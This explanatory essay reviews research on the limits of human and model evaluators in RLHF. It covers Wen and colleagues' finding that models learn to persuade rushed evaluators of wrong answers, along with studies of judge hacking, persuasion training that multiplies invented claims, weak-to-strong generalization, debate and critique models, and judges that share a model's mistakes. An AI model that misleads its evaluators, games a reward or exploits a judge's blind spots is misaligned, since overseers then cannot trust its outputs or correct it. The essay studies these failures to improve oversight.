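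Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a model's answers are right and 35% of its arguments are polished, whether or not the answer is right. Evaluators approve 80% of polished arguments and 20% of plain ones, without noticing which answers are right, so they approve 41% of wrong answers. If the reward is the chance of approval and the penalty strength is 0.35 ($\lambda\approx2.9$), training raises the share of polished arguments to 75%. Evaluators then approve 65% of wrong answers, and half of the answers are still right.

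These numbers match the rise in false positives with the task-specific reward, but the evaluators in the example judge each argument as they did before. Wen and colleagues describe their result as RLHF weakening people's ability to evaluate. A simpler reading is that people's ability stayed the same and the model's outputs became harder to judge.

### The passage that the reward model never saw

Chandna and colleagues set out to build on the study and found serious problems in its code. The reward models on the reading task received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage needed to check it. They could therefore reward little besides how plausible the argument sounded.

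The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. When they reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

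They then repeated the experiment with the general reward and gave both models the full passage. This required switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and they also had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result may therefore also depend on the older model or its prompts.

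The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, the experiment with the task-specific reward, or the human study.

Wen's team replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check long sources either. That limit is reasonable to simulate, but this setup exaggerates the problem. The human evaluators, unlike the reward model, could look up a quotation in the passage, even in three minutes. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission and presents the training as standard RLHF.

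The human results still show that people with little time approve more wrong answers after a model has trained on a reward that can't distinguish true answers from false ones, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming result is somewhat stronger evidence because its reward depended on running the code. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users, who differ from paid annotators.

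### Would more time or expertise close the gap?

On these two tasks, more time would probably close most of the gap. People without a deadline wrote the correct answers to the reading questions, and a programmer who ran all the official tests would reject every wrong program. But the people who wrote the reading answers presumably weren't shown a model's argument for the wrong option. Wen and colleagues tried only one time limit per task and didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so nobody knows how quickly errors would fall with more time or expertise. Many real labels come from people with even less time, and Wen and colleagues give the example of one minute for anonymous users who rate chatbots.

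Larger models could change the result in either direction. The experiment with full passages suggests that a model has less to gain from defending a wrong answer when it can find the right one. But on questions it can't answer, a larger model may produce more persuasive arguments for a wrong choice.

Participants in the study also judged whether a single output was correct, while RLHF evaluators usually choose the better of two responses. Seeing arguments for opposite answers might help evaluators find the weaknesses in each, but they lose that advantage when both responses make the same mistake.

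### When the evaluator is another model

Developers increasingly use language models as evaluators, and recent studies have found that these models' approval can also rise when correctness does not. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small models on a larger model's verdicts. In one example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to add 5, 8 and 28 pictures. Its working was fluent, but it gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

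That small model's accuracy stayed flat when it trained on the judge's verdicts, but rose by 5.4 percentage points, plus or minus about 4, when it trained on whether its answers were correct. The judge's errors therefore kept it from improving. An even smaller model gained nothing detectable from either reward in 150 steps, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judge.

Moral questions have no such answer key. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on its own judgements of moral arguments became more decisive, but its moral judgement didn't improve. When the model judged arguments written by people, its overall preference agreed most closely with its preference for rhetoric, which was also its worst predictor of what people preferred. Yang and colleagues describe a related failure in models rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own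 answers. Performance can improve at first, then collapse as the model learns to give the same wrong answers consistently.

A better judge may help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models severely exploited judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first. With judges that reasoned first, scores from a separate, much larger model also rose during training, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The larger model served as the gold standard, but it can also make mistakes, so the late jump could mean either that the answers improved or that the trained model had learned a style that both judges score highly.

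### Persuasion as indirect evidence

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world championship debaters. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

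The AI's advantage came mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. Supplying so much information could cause trouble for an evaluator with a deadline. If each claim takes half a minute to check, the evaluator can check only six in three minutes, however many the answer contains.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained only to change a listener's beliefs became better at it but also made up more facts. On one test set, with listeners set up to be stubborn, invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. Unlike in Wen and colleagues' study, the training explicitly rewarded persuasion, so the result doesn't show that rewarding helpfulness would have the same effect.

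These persuasion results are relevant to the risk, but they don't measure errors in preference labels. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much a conversation persuaded people, whereas an evaluator judges which of two responses is better. Someone can change their mind for good reasons, and an annotator who knows that an answer may be wrong might be harder to persuade than someone in an ordinary conversation. To measure those errors, researchers would need to give annotators pairs in which one response is known to be better, and vary how persuasively a model argues for the worse one.

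## Weaker judges and assisted judges

A model may become more capable than the evaluator whose judgements it is trained on. A large model has already learned a great deal in pre-training, so comparisons may only need to show which of the qualities it can recognise people want. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training larger models on labels produced by smaller ones.

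### Small models labelling data for large ones

The small model stands in for a human evaluator who has fallen behind. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train the small model, called the supervisor, on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train the larger model, called the student, on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

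The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the student's gain over the supervisor as a share of the largest gain it could have made:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

In a side experiment on recognising images, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 41.5%. PGR measures how much of a model's ability survives bad labels, so a less accurate student can have a higher PGR. A smaller student had a PGR of 57.8% but was right only 60.7% of the time, because its ceiling was 63.7%.

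The main experiments used pre-trained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest.

| Task | What the supervisor labels | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Which of two classes an example belongs to | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size |
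| ChatGPT reward modelling | Which of two responses people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the improvement was smallest on the task that matters most for RLHF. If a supervisor agreed with people on 60% of pairs and the ceiling was 70%, a PGR of 10% would mean the student agreed with people on 61%.

Burns and colleagues leave the reason for this difference open. Pre-training may give a model a clearer representation of whether a statement is true than of which response a particular group of contractors would choose.

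### The same responses with worse labels

The reward-modelling experiment changes the judge but not the responses. Burns and colleagues took the comparisons behind ChatGPT's reward models, trained the supervisor on half of them and had it relabel the other half. They sampled no new responses, so coverage stayed the same and the shortfall from the ceiling comes from the labels. Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2-Chat changed the responses as well, so the two effects can't be separated in this way.

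The "correct" labels in this experiment are people's choices. A student that reached the ceiling would predict those choices as well as the larger model can, including any that favour a wrong answer. Burns and colleagues also trained no policy on the reward model's scores, so they didn't test for the kind of failure seen in the heavily optimised Reddit summaries. They list that test as future work.

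On the language benchmarks, the team added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Passing labels up through models of intermediate size helped in chess but not in reward modelling.

First training the student to imitate all the responses in the comparison data, good and bad, without the labels, did help the reward models. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 points. Stopping training at the best moment brought it to between 30% and 40%. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy rose at first and then fell within a single pass through the data, as the student learned the supervisor's mistakes. But the team needed correct labels to find the best moment to stop, and developers who had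 those wouldn't need the weak supervisor's labels.

### Where small models differ from people

The analogy with human evaluators is probably too optimistic. Language models learn from human writing and may become very good at predicting what people will say, so a model trained on people's labels could learn to predict the evaluator's verdict, mistakes included. The students had no such practice in predicting small models, and the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than the smaller ones did.

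The other problem is that the pre-training data probably contained questions much like those in the benchmarks, with answers that people had written. Knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to bring out. The image experiment avoids this problem because its students saw no labels in pre-training, and they still recovered about half the gap.

In another respect, the analogy understates what human judges can do. A person can look something up, run the code or ask a colleague, while the supervisor labels each example in one go.

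Human evaluators may also be reliable on easy questions but unreliable on hard ones. Burns and colleagues simulated this by training models on the correct answers to easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on the average puzzle but did no better, and sometimes slightly worse, on puzzles rated 2000 or above. On the language benchmarks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. Accurate judgement of easy cases therefore carries over to hard ones in only some subjects.

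### Newer tests on public preference data

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the reward-modelling experiment with public data. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model labelled comparisons for an 8-billion-parameter one, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model did the same for an 8-billion-parameter one. Three of the datasets concern helpfulness and three concern harmlessness.

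With plain training on weak labels, the Llama students recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap on held-out pairs from the same dataset. A figure above 100% means the student beat the model trained on the original labels. These figures are far above the 10% from 2023, but the gaps were only about 2 to 5 percentage points, and the Llama students were instruction-tuned chat models that may have learned similar preferences beforehand. Three of the six Qwen students did worse than their supervisors.

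PGR is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the Qwen ceiling was only about 0.26 points above the supervisor. A student that gained 0.45 points therefore had a PGR of 173%, and one that gained 2.75 points had a PGR of over 1,000%.

Le and colleagues also tested each student on the other datasets in its category. A Llama student trained on UltraFeedback, a helpfulness dataset, beat its supervisor by 1.7 points on UltraFeedback's test pairs but by only 0.6 on Anthropic's. Across all experiments, plain students fell 1.0 points short of the ceiling on their own dataset and 6.4 points short on the others.

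Better labels would have closed little of that second gap. The weak supervisor accounted for only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points, and the rest remained when the student learned from the original labels. The datasets differ in their prompts, response styles and what their annotators were looking for. The experiments can't show which difference matters most, but a better judge of the original pairs would remove none of them.

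The team's own method, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its internal representation of a response moves away from that of a frozen copy of the starting model. This reduced the performance drop that weak labels caused on other datasets to about 0.2 points. But one Qwen student trained this way was 2.6 points worse than its supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

### Noisy, blind and biased judges

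Two sets of labels with the same accuracy can do very different amounts of harm. Burns and colleagues showed this by adding errors to labels on purpose. A student model trained on randomly flipped labels became much more accurate than those labels, but it hardly improved on its labels when the errors came from a supervisor it could reproduce exactly.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result for regression, where models predict numbers, that helps to explain this:

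$$\text{err}(\text{student},\text{truth})\;\le\;\text{err}(\text{supervisor},\text{truth})-\text{err}(\text{student},\text{supervisor})$$

Here err is the average squared difference. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student differs from the supervisor's labels by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The simplest case is a student that picks the closest fit to the labels from a convex set of functions that contains the truth. Random errors have no pattern the student can fit, so they stay in the last term and the student doesn't learn them. If the student can fit the errors perfectly, the last term is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. Reward models learn from choices, not numbers, so the inequality doesn't apply to them directly.

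An evaluator can be noisy, blind or biased on a pair of responses. A noisy evaluator picks the better response more often than not, a blind evaluator can't tell which is better, and a biased evaluator tends to pick the worse one. The table shows how often a majority vote is right in an invented example with independent labels.

| Evaluator | One label | 11 labels | 101 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 60% | 75% | 98% |
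| Blind | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Biased | 40% | 25% | 2% |

Collecting more labels averages out noise, but it doesn't help when evaluators can't tell the responses apart, like the evaluator in the crash example who can't distinguish the fix from the workaround. When evaluators are biased, like the one who overrates the harmful patch, more labels make the biased verdict more certain.

Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these faults, because one evaluator can have all of them on different pairs. Someone who is always right on 20% of pairs and guesses on the rest is right 60% of the time, the same as the noisy evaluator in the table. A hundred more labels from that person wouldn't help determine the right answers for the other 80%. Asking the same evaluator about the same pair several times would help separate noise from bias, but a consistent answer can still be wrong, so someone also has to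 know the right answer to some of the pairs.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, formally defines blindness. Two inputs are equivalent for a judge if the judge perceives them as the same. Any verdict based only on what the judge perceives must then be the same for both. If the judge scores two equivalent responses separately, they get equal scores and an even chance of being preferred.

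In comparisons, Mahran counts the two inputs shown together as a third input. Someone who can't say whether a single photograph is slightly too dark may see it at once beside a brighter copy. A judge is blind in a comparison only if the pair looks the same to it in either order. It then chooses the same position both times, so each response wins once and random ordering favours neither.

The result is nearly a tautology, but it is useful for checking a proposed remedy. For example, no amount of further labelling could have taught the reward model in the reading study to tell real quotations from invented ones without the passage. Mahran also proves that adding a judge to a panel lets it draw more distinctions only if the new judge can separate some pair that the existing panel can't. However, a biased judge can see a difference and still rank the pair the wrong way round. The theory also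 assumes that a judge either always or never notices a given flaw, whereas most real evaluators notice it some of the time.

A reward model can sometimes rank a pair correctly even when the evaluator could not see the difference between the two responses, by applying what it learned from other pairs. Weak-to-strong training depends on this. The alternative is to help the evaluator see the difference.

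### Critiques and debates

A critique points to a possible flaw, so the evaluator only has to check it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models on human-written critiques of summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who didn't. Critiques also helped with summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead. Yang and colleagues cite this work to support the point that evaluators may need a model's help when tasks approach expert difficulty.

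An evaluator who finds more flaws still has to weigh them against each other to choose the better response. The study also found signs that the models could detect some flaws without describing them in a critique, so a critique that listed no flaws didn't prove that the summary had none.

OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, introduced in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as a reviewer would. This gave the researchers known flaws to train and test the critic on. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critic's review to a human contractor's in 63% of cases, and the critic caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

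The critic also reported bugs that weren't there, and settings that made it catch more real bugs produced more false alarms. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. OpenAI said reviewers with the critic's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

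Both experiments used models that are now far out of date. Current critics are surely better at finding flaws, but the answers they check are also better. These critics were also trained on human judgements of critiques, so a critic could learn to report convincing faults instead of real ones.

Debate gives the evaluator an argument from each side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models read a passage and argue for different answers to a question about it, while the judges couldn't read the passage. Compared with no debate, this raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for model judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate again helped model judges who lacked a text that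 the debaters could read. When judges had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed compared with asking the judge directly. Debate seems to help most when it passes on information that the judge lacks, and it is less dependable when the judge has the information but can't reason well enough about it.

A more recent result shows that assistance can make labels much worse. Le and colleagues tested SEAM, a 2025 method in which the strong model writes principles and reasons to guide the labelling and the weak model makes the final choice. On average, students trained on these assisted labels fell 8.7 points short of the ceiling on their own dataset, compared with 1.0 for plain weak labels. In the worst Llama case, the student was 15.7 points less accurate than its supervisor, yet it did better on two other datasets than a student trained on plain labels. Perhaps the strong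 model's principles steered the labels towards a general idea of helpfulness and away from what that dataset's annotators preferred. Critics of code have an advantage here, because whether a program has a bug doesn't depend on who reviews it.

### Judges that share the model's mistakes

Language models used as judges may miss the same errors as the models they evaluate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models make the same mistakes, adjusting for each model's accuracy. Model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The team also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that weak-to-strong training works better when the supervisor and the student know different things.

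Shared mistakes greatly reduce the value of a panel. If $n$ labels each have a correlation of $\rho$ with every other, their average is only as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent labels. With a correlation of 0.2, 101 labels are worth about five, and no number of further labels can take the total above that. Five judges with different blind spots could therefore be more useful than a hundred copies of one.

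*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tests whether a model can judge a correction it couldn't have made. The study used 500 difficult questions, mostly on programming and mathematics, with strong answers from OpenAI's o3. Another model wrote four versions of each answer, each with one flaw of a different kind. One kind was the removal of an essential detail, such as the condition that stops a database command from deleting every user. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised every flawed answer twice, once with a note explaining the fix and once without.

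The researchers kept the 574 cases in which Qwen removed the flaw only when it had the note. A judge should always prefer the corrected version in these pairs. Gemini 3 Flash then judged the pairs without seeing the note. It chose the corrected version 87.7% of the time when it could fix the flaw unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the note to fix it.

Gemini could therefore usually recognise a fix that it had failed to find. The drop is real but moderate, and it doesn't show that failing to fix a flaw causes a model to miss it, since some flaws are harder for everyone. The second group contains at most 205 pairs, so its figure is uncertain by at least six points either way.

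A stronger judge helped when it was much more capable than the model that wrote the revisions. On the Qwen pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 68% for Qwen itself. On the 205 pairs where Gemini 3 Flash's revision had needed the note, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly only 54.6% of the time, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the verdicts counted as errors were ties.

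When a model judge compared the original answers with versions that differed only in the flaw, it preferred the originals at least 96.6% of the time. The revisions also differed in other ways, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge favoured changes of style over changes of content. The judge may well have detected many of these flaws but given more weight to tidier formatting, which would be a bias rather than a failure to detect them.

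A model also decided which revisions had removed the flaw, though it could see the correct fix. Its verdicts agreed well with human checks on the inserted flaws, with a kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but on feedback from real conversations the kappa was only 0.24. The judge did even worse on that data, but the answer key there is too unreliable for the figures to mean much.

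Models can also share people's priorities more closely when they judge than when they write. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) ranked how strongly qualities such as length and fluency influenced people and models. When models chose between responses, the best model's ranking correlated with people's at 0.82. When models wrote responses meant to earn different scores, the best correlation was 0.29, and they relied far too much on length.

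A correct verdict helps a model revise its work even without an explanation. In a smaller test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Qwen removed 49% of the flaws with no feedback and 60% when told only that its answer was wrong. It removed 66% when told what the problem was and 81% when the fix was explained. Someone who can see that an answer is wrong but couldn't correct it can therefore still help the model improve it.

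People wouldn't necessarily have been better judges of the revisions than the models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people compare a small number of the pairs and found the task too difficult to repeat for the whole dataset. The answers were so long that small details were hard to follow, and they covered too many specialist subjects.
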